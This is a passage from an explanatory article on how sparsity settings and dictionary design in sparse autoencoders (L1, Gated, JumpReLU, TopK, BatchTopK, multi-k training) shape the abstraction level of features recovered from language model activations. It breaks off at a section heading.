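# How Sparsity and Dictionary Design Set the Abstraction Level of Features Found by Sparse Autoencoders in Language Models

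## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and what makes one feature more abstract than another?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It approximates each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list, and researchers hope that each entry stands for one concept a person could name. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the inner parts of neural networks produce their outputs. Two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different lists. One may have a single entry for "punctuation mark", while another has separate entries for "comma" and "period" and none for punctuation in general. Either may also have entries that blend several concepts and match none of them well. Much of the difference between lists comes from settings that researchers choose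 before training.

### Activations as sums of directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the vector that passes from layer to layer has 512 entries. A single entry, or neuron, rarely stands for one concept in a language model. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

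Work on SAEs therefore starts from a different assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons, and that the directions of all the concepts present on a token simply add up. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, use the token "Canada" as an illustration. Its activation vector might be a sum of this kind:

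$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{Canada}} \approx z_1\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{country}} + z_2\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{North America}} + z_3\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{starts with C}} + z_4\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{noun}}$$

Each $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction of one concept, and each $z$ measures how strongly that concept is present. A feature is a concept that the language model itself represents in this way. The general form is $\mathbf{x} = \sum_i z_i \mathbf{v}_i$, where the sum runs over all the model's features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses this equation as its definition of linear representation. On any one token, nearly all the $z_i$ are zero, because a piece of text expresses only a small fraction of possible concepts.

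Even without superposition, each neuron takes part in many features if the features' directions spread over many neurons. In superposition, the model also represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features cannot all be at right angles to one another. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions and varied how often the features were present. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

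Packing features this way causes interference. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a reading along one feature's direction also picks up about 0.31 of its neighbour's value whenever the neighbour is present. If both features are rare, this seldom happens, and setting small or negative readings to zero removes some of the remaining noise. Interference is much easier to limit in spaces with more dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but as Elhage and colleagues point out, the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$.

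Suppose a model has $m$ features, at most $k$ of them are active at once, and each must be readable with a single linear measurement. Garg and colleagues proved that a number of neurons proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough, and that the number needed cannot be much smaller. The number of neurons needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features, but roughly with the square of the number active at once. This is the formal reason why sparsity, meaning few active features per token, matters so much to the approach.

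Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form of the linear assumption, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has clear counterexamples. For example, some language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on a circle. The weak form has plenty of support, but whether a concept appears linear can depend on how one describes it. Lee and colleagues report experiments on a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers for "black" and "white" discs reached only 62–75% accuracy on the model's activations, while classifiers for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. An SAE can only list directions, so it probably suits much of what a language model represents and fits the rest poorly.

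### Encoder, decoder and loss

If activations are sums of a few feature directions, one can try to recover the directions from the activations alone. An SAE does this in two steps. The encoder turns the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a much longer list of numbers $\mathbf{a}$, most of them zero, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ of the original vector:

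$$\mathbf{a} = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}$. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and in many versions small positive values too. Each entry $a_j$ is the activation of one latent, the basic unit of the autoencoder. A latent has a row in the encoder, which determines when and how strongly it fires, and a column in the decoder, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. On the token "Canada", a good SAE would fire one latent for "country", one for "North America" and so on, and the sum of their decoder directions would be close to the original vector.

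Training adjusts the SAE to minimise a loss with two main parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{a})$$

Here $\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$ is the squared reconstruction error, $S$ is a penalty that grows as more latents fire or fire more strongly, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Some designs replace the penalty with a cap on the number of active latents, and many add a term to revive latents that have stopped firing. Training the SAE doesn't change the language model and uses no labels specifying which concepts to find.

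Two fuller papers on SAEs for language models appeared in autumn 2023, after researchers had tried the approach in interim reports. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M and scored each direction by how well a written description of it predicted where it would fire. On average, these directions scored better than single neurons and directions from older methods such as principal component analysis, but the advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last one. A few weeks later, Bricken and colleagues decomposed the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions, and examined the dictionary of 4,096 in detail.

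Both papers used the word "feature" for what the SAE learned as well as for what the language model represents. In *Gemma Scope*, a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) used "latent" only for the SAE's learned directions, and much later work has done the same. The distinction matters because a latent can appear to match one of the model's features without doing so. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that fires on Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, so the label is fair. But the latent did not fire on several instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where another latent specific to Arabic script fired instead. This latent alone therefore doesn't show whether the model has one feature for Arabic script or several.

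An SAE's dictionary is the full set of its decoder directions, and its width is the number of latents. For Gemma 2 2B, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from about 16,400 to about one million. Even the widest dictionaries probably have fewer latents than the model has features, though nobody knows how many features it has.

L0 is the average number of latents that fire per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents with an L0 of 40, more than 99.7% of the latents are inactive on a typical token.

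Variance explained measures how much of the variation in the activations the reconstruction reproduces:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}]\|_2^2}$$

An SAE that reconstructs activations perfectly scores 1 on variance explained, and one that always returns the average activation scores 0. The measure treats every part of the activation alike, whether or not the language model uses it. Lieberum and colleagues therefore relied mainly on a different test, in which they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. Small errors in the vector passed between layers worsened prediction more than errors in a single component's output, even when the variance explained was about the same.

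### Broad and narrow features

"Punctuation mark" is intuitively more abstract than "comma". SAE researchers need a definition they can check against data, and they usually base it on when features are active. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call one feature the parent of another, its child, if the parent is active whenever the child is. Every comma is a punctuation mark, so "punctuation mark" is a parent of "comma". In their experiments, the parent is "starts with S" and the child is the word "short". A feature's abstraction level is its place in a chain of parents and children, such as "animal" above "dog" above "golden retriever".

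Under this rule, a parent is active at least as often as any of its children, but a common feature is not necessarily a parent. "Starts with C" and "country" both apply to "Canada", but neither is the parent of the other, because "France" is a country that doesn't start with C, and "cat" starts with C but isn't a country. Most pairs of features have no order between them. Abstraction in this sense also depends on the text examined. If a concept only ever appeared alongside a broader but unrelated one, the two would count as child and parent under this rule.

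In synthetic data a researcher can impose the rule by construction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, and arrange 10,880 of these features in trees. Whenever a parent is inactive, the generator sets its children to zero. In a real language model nobody has the list of true features, so researchers have to apply the rule to latents, and they relax it to allow for noise. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, give the standard form. A latent $p$ counts as a parent of a latent $c$ if

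$$\frac{\text{number of tokens on which } p \text{ and } c \text{ both fire}}{\text{number of tokens on which } c \text{ fires}} > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher picks. They call this condition activation coverage and argue that it is necessary but not sufficient. One latent in their study fired on about 20% of all tokens and had no discernible meaning, yet many narrower latents had perfect coverage scores with it as their parent. The formula also counts the faintest activation of $p$ as firing, which lets in accidental pairs.

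Real dictionaries contain latents of differing breadth. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, mapped the 36,864 latents of an SAE for the small model SmolLM2 and found a cluster of punctuation latents. It includes one for a range of sentence-boundary markers, one for sentence endings such as periods and ellipses, and a rare one for dashes and list markers. They grouped the latents by the similarity of machine-written descriptions and did not test whether the narrow ones fire only when a broad one does, so these latents share a topic but may not be parent and child in the strict sense.

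### Sparsity as a stand-in for interpretability

Recovering 4,096 latent values from 512 neurons involves more unknowns than equations, so without a further condition there are infinitely many solutions. If the model's own features are sparse, requiring few active latents is a sensible way to choose among those solutions. Bricken and colleagues made this argument in 2023, and it remains the main justification for the method.

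The training loss measures reconstruction error and sparsity, not meaning. Suppose the language model represents a comma by adding a direction for "punctuation mark" to a direction for "comma". A dictionary faithful to the model would use two latents, one for each direction. But a single latent that points along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the same vector. The reconstruction error is equal and the code is sparser, so training favours the less faithful dictionary. The latent for punctuation marks can then vanish from the dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting, or stop firing on commas, which they call feature absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) therefore call sparsity "only an imperfect proxy for interpretability" in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*.

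There is also no agreed measurement to use instead. Bricken and colleagues found no satisfactory single number to guide training, so they used several signals, including inspecting the latents by hand. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, distinguishes whether an SAE recovers true structure from whether its latents have clear descriptions, whether the model uses them and whether they are useful for some task. An SAE can do well on one of these and badly on another. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score on such an evaluation is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary matches the model's features.

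The loss does not fix the level of abstraction, so it depends heavily on the researcher's settings. The first is L0, the number of latents that may fire on a token. Much of the literature has treated L0 as a free choice that trades sparsity against reconstruction, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso dispute this in *Sparse but Wrong*. The second is the total number of latents, since a wider dictionary has room for "comma" and "period" where a narrow one may have room only for "punctuation mark". The third is how the latents are organised. In a standard SAE, they form a flat list in no meaningful order. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must each larger group that contains them, which pushes broad concepts to the front. In a tree-shaped SAE, the architecture lets a child latent fire only when its parent does.

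## How do training methods control how many latents fire?

The SAE loss includes a sparsity penalty $S(\mathbf{a})$. The natural penalty is the number of latents that fire, but training can't use that number directly. Gradient descent relies on how the loss changes when the parameters change slightly, and most small changes leave the count constant until it suddenly jumps. SAE training methods differ mainly in how they get around this problem, and the workaround affects both which directions the dictionary learns and how many latents fire.

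### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

The early SAEs for language models, including those of Bricken and colleagues, penalised the sum of the activations instead of their number. This sum is the L1 norm:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j$$

The sum changes smoothly, so gradient descent can reduce it. The encoder's ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, switches off any latent that the penalty pushes down far enough.

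The L1 norm penalises how strongly a latent fires as well as whether it fires. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect with a single latent that should reconstruct the value 1. If the latent's activation is $a$, the loss is $(1-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is lowest at $a = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the latent therefore learns to output one half, even though it could reconstruct the value perfectly. Researchers call this systematic underestimate shrinkage, and it gets worse as $\lambda$ rises.

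An SAE could also lower the penalty without reducing the number of active latents. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder direction at 1, or by weighting each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a further problem, caused by ReLU. The encoder's output for a latent is often slightly positive even when the concept is absent, and ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering the encoder's offset removes them but also lowers every correct activation by the same amount.

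### Gated and JumpReLU SAEs

The Gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues introduced in April 2024, uses separate calculations for whether a latent fires and how strongly. Let $h_j$ be the pre-activation of latent $j$, the value that the encoder computes before any cut-off. A Gated SAE computes two of them:

$$a_j = \mathbb{1}\big[h^{\text{gate}}_j > 0\big] \cdot \text{ReLU}\big(h^{\text{mag}}_j\big)$$

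The first factor is 1 or 0 and switches the latent on or off. The second sets its strength. Both use the same encoder direction and differ only in scale and offset, so the design adds just two parameters per latent. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \big\|\text{ReLU}(\mathbf{h}^{\text{gate}})\big\|_1 + \big\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{frozen}}\big(\text{ReLU}(\mathbf{h}^{\text{gate}})\big)\big\|_2^2$$

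The last term is needed because an on/off switch passes no gradient back to the gate. It trains the gate's pre-activations to reconstruct the input through a frozen copy of the decoder, so the gate learns to detect useful latents while the penalty has no direct effect on the real decoder.

Gated SAEs removed the shrinkage and needed about half as many active latents for comparable reconstruction, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. To test how much of the gain came from correcting activation strengths, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of an ordinary L1 SAE and retrained only the scale and offset of each activation. This removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the improvement. Most of the gain therefore came from better encoder and decoder directions, which means the L1 penalty had also been distorting the dictionary.

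With shared encoder directions, a Gated SAE is mathematically equivalent to a simpler design, the JumpReLU SAE, which *Jumping Ahead* introduced in July 2024 with a different training loss. Each latent has its own learned threshold $\theta_j$:

$$a_j = \begin{cases} h_j & \text{if } h_j > \theta_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{a}\|_0$$

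Here $\|\mathbf{a}\|_0$ is the actual number of active latents. An activation above the threshold passes through at full strength, so nothing shrinks.

The count still gives no gradient on any single token. But the average loss over many tokens does change smoothly with the threshold, because raising it slightly switches the latent off on a few more tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived the gradient of that average:

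$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_j} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_j \mid h_j = \theta_j\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_j(\theta_j)$$

The term $I_j$ is the increase in reconstruction error from losing the latent on tokens where it only just fires, $\lambda$ is the reduction in the sparsity penalty from having one fewer active latent, and $p_j(\theta_j)$ measures how common such borderline tokens are. The threshold rises while $I_j$ is below $\lambda$ and falls while it is above. The estimate uses only pre-activations within a narrow window around the threshold, and it becomes noisy if the window is too narrow or biased if it is too wide.

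*AbsTopK* (2025) places these designs in a common framework, in which each activation function outputs the value that best balances closeness to the pre-activation against a sparsity penalty. An L1 penalty gives ReLU as its weight approaches zero, while penalties on the number of active latents give JumpReLU and the TopK function described below.

With JumpReLU, researchers can't set L0 directly, and the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ needed for a given L0 varies between models. To compare SAEs at 16, 32 and 64 active latents, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) set $\lambda$ to 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, but to 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B. *Jumping Ahead* suggests penalizing the distance from a target L0, using $\lambda(\|\mathbf{a}\|_0 / L_0^{\text{target}} - 1)^2$, but training doesn't always reach the target. In *Analysis of Variational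 Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which added random noise to the pre-activations, SAEs with a target of 256 ended at 122 and 203 in the two noisiest settings and overshot by 30% in another.

### TopK and BatchTopK

A cap on the number of active latents avoids the penalty altogether. Makhzani and Frey proposed this for small image datasets in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) brought it to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their largest dictionary had 16 million latents and used activations from GPT-4. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero:

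$$\mathbf{a} = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})\big) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$$

L0 is then $k$. To check for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues froze the decoder and the choice of active latents in trained SAEs and re-optimised only the latents' strengths. The strengths rose on average in ReLU SAEs, as expected if the penalty had been shrinking them, but not in TopK SAEs.

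The drawback of TopK is that every token gets the same number of latents, however much or little it expresses. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compares the latents active on a plain noun with those active once compatible adjectives make the phrase more specific. Ideally, the more specific phrase would keep the noun's latents and add some. The paper points out that a TopK SAE can't do this, because each new latent pushes out an old one.

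BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, applies the cap to a whole batch of tokens. With $n$ tokens in the batch, it keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations wherever they occur. Suppose $k = 2$ and the batch has two tokens, each with three candidate latents:

| Token | Activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 3 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
| B | 2, 1, 0.5 | 2, 1 | 2 |

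TopK and BatchTopK both keep four activations, an average of two per token. If the decoder directions are at right angles and the activations are accurate, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped values. TopK drops 3 and 0.5, for an error of 9.25, while BatchTopK drops 1 and 0.5, for an error of 1.25.

Token A gets the extra latent because its activations are larger, which doesn't mean it expresses more concepts. Some researchers, including Gao and colleagues, scale all input vectors to the same length before training, which removes the simplest form of this effect.

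Within a batch, a token's code depends on its neighbours. Suppose B shares its batch with a token C whose activations are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. The four largest values are now 2, 1, 0.9 and 0.5, so B keeps all three of its latents instead of one. That would be awkward in use, where the same activation should always get the same code. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the batch rule with one fixed threshold, the smallest activation that survives in a batch, averaged over many batches:

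$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{batches}}\Big[\min\{a_{ij} : a_{ij} > 0\}\Big]$$

In the example, the smallest activations kept are 2 in the first batch and 0.5 in the second, so $\theta = 1.25$, and B keeps only its strongest latent whichever tokens share its batch. Real batches contain thousands of tokens, so the cut-off should vary far less between them. A trained BatchTopK SAE is therefore a JumpReLU SAE in which all latents share one threshold instead of each having its own.

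Switching to a fixed threshold has little effect on reconstruction quality. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) made this switch in SAEs with an L0 of 64. Variance explained rose by 0.0013 for BatchTopK and fell from 0.8577 to 0.8511 for ordinary TopK.

In BatchTopK SAEs, the number of active latents varies widely between tokens. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda found some tokens with only one and others with more than 80. Many of the lowest counts were for the token that marks the start of every text, which carries almost no information. They also found that BatchTopK improved reconstruction over TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, but they did not test whether its latents were easier to interpret. The language-model SAEs in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) use BatchTopK with a fixed threshold after training.

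Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, warn that ranking by strength can also create an "activation lottery", in which rare but very strong latents crowd out weaker ones that carry more information. Their Sampled-SAE scores each latent over the whole batch, keeps a pool of the $K\ell$ highest-scoring latents, and applies the cap within that pool. With $\ell = 1$, every token draws on the same $K$ latents, and as $\ell$ grows the method approaches BatchTopK. One of their scores is the size of a latent's activations across the batch, which grows with the number of tokens it fires on. A small pool should therefore favour common latents, which are more likely to be broad.

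### Dead latents

A latent that is never selected to fire adds nothing to the reconstruction, so it receives no gradient and its directions stop changing. It stays inactive unless changes in the rest of the SAE make it fire. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens. They found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, and they cite an earlier dictionary of 34 million latents in which only 12 million were alive.

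Two measures did most to help. The first is to start each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, so that it initially responds to the pattern it writes. The second is an auxiliary loss called AuxK. It takes the error left by the live latents, $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and has the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, produce a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ of it:

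$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\, \|\mathbf{e} - \hat{\mathbf{e}}\|_2^2, \qquad \alpha \approx \tfrac{1}{32}$$

The dead latents now receive a gradient that trains them to reconstruct what the live latents leave out. With both measures, 7% of the latents in the 16-million dictionary were dead, and AuxK added only about 10% to the compute. BatchTopK also uses the AuxK loss, but JumpReLU SAEs had few dead latents without it in the *Jumping Ahead* experiments.

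AuxK is still standard in 2026. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) applies BatchTopK to a physics model. The final training run left 286 dead latents without AuxK and none with it, and reconstruction quality was nearly the same.

Dead latents make the nominal width of a dictionary misleading, and the value of $k$ has a large effect on how many there are. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) gives the share of latents that fired at least once on an evaluation set, for TopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

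| $k$ | 4,096 latents | 16,384 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.8% | 98.6% | 90.3% |
| 80 | 100.0% | 99.3% | 79.6% |
| 160 | 99.5% | 94.6% | 66.1% |
| 320 | 66.3% | 46.3% | 25.5% |
| 640 | 23.3% | 6.8% | 2.6% |

At $k = 640$, the three dictionaries had roughly 950, 1,100 and 1,700 working latents, so a sixteenfold increase in width less than doubled the number of working latents. Some silent latents may be alive but fire too rarely to appear in the evaluation text. Rarity can't explain most of the drop, because at $k = 20$, where each latent fires less often on average, the same test found 90% of the widest dictionary active. A comparison of broad and narrow features across widths therefore needs the number of live latents as well as the total number.

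### Letting the count follow the input

*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) treats sparsity as a fixed number of activations to allocate across a batch of tokens. TopK gives every token the same number of active latents. Mutual Choice SAEs keep the largest pre-activations in the whole batch, regardless of token or latent, which is essentially BatchTopK, developed at about the same time. Feature Choice SAEs instead have each latent fire on a set number of tokens, the ones where its pre-activation is highest, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

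The quotas are unequal. In published TopK SAEs, Ayonrinde found that how often a latent fires falls with its rank $i$ roughly as a Zipf curve, the same kind of law that describes word frequencies, and set the quotas to match:

$$m_i \propto \frac{1}{(i + \beta)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha \approx 1,\ \ \beta \approx 6.8 \text{ for GPT-2 Small}$$

These quotas recovered over 10% more of the language model's performance than equal quotas did. This suggests that a dictionary needs a few very common latents and many rare ones. But the curve describes the latents of earlier SAEs, whose frequencies may differ from those of the model's own features, so the quotas could reproduce any distortion in those SAEs.

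The first stage of training uses Mutual Choice with AuxK and a second auxiliary loss for latents that are still alive but fire much less often than the curve predicts. The second stage fine-tunes with the quotas and needs no auxiliary loss. Ayonrinde reports no dead latents in dictionaries with 16 million and 34 million latents, compared with 7% in the 16-million-latent TopK dictionary of Gao and colleagues, which used a much larger language model. The quotas rule out dead latents because they force every latent to fire somewhere in each batch. A latent with nothing useful to represent still fires on the tokens that score highest for it, so the absence of dead latents doesn't show that all the latents are meaningful.

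Later designs try to choose the count for each input more directly. *AdaptiveK* (2025) trains a linear probe, a simple predictor, to estimate a text's complexity from the activations, and uses that estimate to set the number of active latents. Two other methods build the choice into the activation function. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) uses sparsemax, which subtracts a common cut-off from all the scores so that the positive remainders sum to one. It keeps few latents active when a few scores dominate and more when many scores are similar. *SoftSAE* (2026) uses a smooth version of TopK, which lets gradient descent learn the value of $k$ for each input.

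*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) shares a budget of active latents across layers instead of tokens. It uses transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a component's output from its input, and selects $K$ latents from all layers together. Its auxiliary loss also pools dead latents across layers.

All of these methods are based on the assumption that some inputs need more latents than others, and the wide spread of counts under BatchTopK supports it. It is much harder to show that they give each input the right number, because text complexity, activation strength and the spread of scores are all indirect signs of how many features the language model is using.

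### One dictionary for several sparsity levels

Researchers may want to change $k$ after training a TopK SAE, to get a shorter or fuller list of active latents. When Gao and colleagues raised $k$, reconstruction kept improving until slightly above the training value, then became substantially worse. Their remedy, Multi-TopK, trains on a weighted sum of the reconstruction losses at two values of $k$, for example $\mathcal{L}(k) + \mathcal{L}(4k)/8$. The resulting SAE worked across the whole range they tested, with slightly worse reconstruction at the original $k$.

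HierarchicalTopK, from Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, extends this to every cap up to a maximum $K$. If $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$ is the reconstruction from the $j$ strongest latents on a token, the loss is the average error over all $j$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_j\|_2^2$$

The strongest latent appears in all $K$ reconstructions and the weakest in only one, so training favours codes whose first few latents capture most of the input. A running sum gives all the reconstructions in one pass, and a training step took 10.05 milliseconds, compared with 9.92 for a similarly optimised TopK. Computing the error at only every eighth value of $j$ worked just as well, but at every 64th value, performance with fewer than $K$ latents dropped markedly.

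Balagansky and colleagues trained a HierarchicalTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents and $K = 128$. It matched or beat separate TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs at all the sparsity levels they compared. They also scored how well automatically written descriptions of latents predicted where those latents fire. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs tended to score lower with $k = 128$ than with $k = 32$, while the HierarchicalTopK SAE scored almost the same at both. When they lowered $k$ on SAEs trained at 128, fewer latents almost stopped firing in the HierarchicalTopK SAE than in the others. These results come from one model and one text dataset, with automated scores in place of human judgement.

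In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained SAEs on CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space. They capped the number of active latents at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the width of the dictionary. One version weights all the caps equally, and the other gives more weight to small ones. Their design, which they call a Matryoshka SAE, nests the sets of *active* latents on each input, whereas the Matryoshka SAEs of Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues nest parts of the dictionary.

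On ImageNet images, with 6,144 latents, the SAE trained with equal weighting explained 99.8% of the variance and the one with the sparser weighting explained 99.3%, compared with 98.9% for a TopK SAE with $k = 256$. The multi-cap SAEs had at most 22 dead latents on the training data, compared with about 300 for TopK. However, Zaigrajew and colleagues remove the cap after training and keep every positive activation. About 17% of the latents (more than 1,000) then fire on a typical image under the sparser weighting, and 25% under the equal weighting. Both counts exceed the CLIP vector's 768 dimensions, so these codes are far less sparse than those in most language-model work.

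Zaigrajew and colleagues argue that small caps on the number of active latents capture coarse concepts and larger ones add fine detail. They test this by rebuilding each vector from a growing number of latents, strongest first, and measuring the reconstruction quality and how well the codes preserve similarities between images. Steady improvement shows that the strongest latents carry the most information, but not that they represent broader concepts. The HierarchicalTopK experiments don't measure how broad the concepts are either.

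Changing $k$ on a trained dictionary can't turn a narrow direction into a broad one, because the decoder stays the same. With $k = 4$, the latents kept on the token "Canada" might be "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". With $k = 2$, only the two strongest remain, and "noun", the broadest, could be dropped. Lowering $k$ can still make a latent look narrower, because the latent then fires only where its concept is prominent. The activation coverage score that Cao and colleagues use to identify parents and children can therefore change with $k$ even though the directions stay the same.

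Training with a different $k$ changes the directions. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that TopK SAEs had a smaller share of strongest latents with a recognisable name than their own design did, and they suggest that strict caps on how many latents fire merge several concepts into one latent. Training for several caps at once also changes the dictionary. Latents in the HierarchicalTopK SAE fired less often and more strongly than those in ordinary SAEs. This is only a weak hint that their concepts are narrower, because a latent for a broad concept would also fire less often if it missed many cases.

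Multi-$k$ training may also not sort concepts by breadth, because the few strongest latents can differ from token to token. A dictionary can therefore do well at small $k$ with many narrow latents, each strong on only a few tokens. Nesting by dictionary size prevents this, because the same small group of latents has to serve every token.

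## What goes wrong when too few or too many latents fire?

In *Sparse but Wrong* (ICML 2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, the number of features active in the language model on an average token. When L0 is above or below that value, the dictionary's directions change and latents stop matching single features. Papers on new SAE designs usually report reconstruction error at several values of L0, as if the choice were a matter of preference between a shorter list of active latents and a somewhat better reconstruction.

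### Five features and a slightly small budget

To test this claim, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built toy models with known features. The smallest has five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions. Each feature is active on 40% of inputs, so two are active on average. The researchers call this average the true L0. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another.

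A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. The researchers then trained a second SAE with an L0 of 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average L0. They initialized it with the correct directions to rule out a bad initialization as the cause of any failure, but training moved it away from them. The latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a component of feature 0 but no component of one another's features.

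When the researchers reversed the correlation to −0.4, the same four latents gained a *negative* component of feature 0. The mixing grew with the strength of the correlation and with the distance from the true L0, and it disappeared when the correlation was zero. Below an L0 of about 1.7, the latents barely resembled the features.

Negative components could be common in language models, because most concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a small negative amount of "Harry Potter". Such mixtures would also affect steering, in which researchers add a latent's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. Adding a mixed direction changes many features at once, in combinations the model may never have processed. The paper suggests this helps explain disappointing steering results, but doesn't test the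 idea.

### Why the wrong dictionary has the lower error

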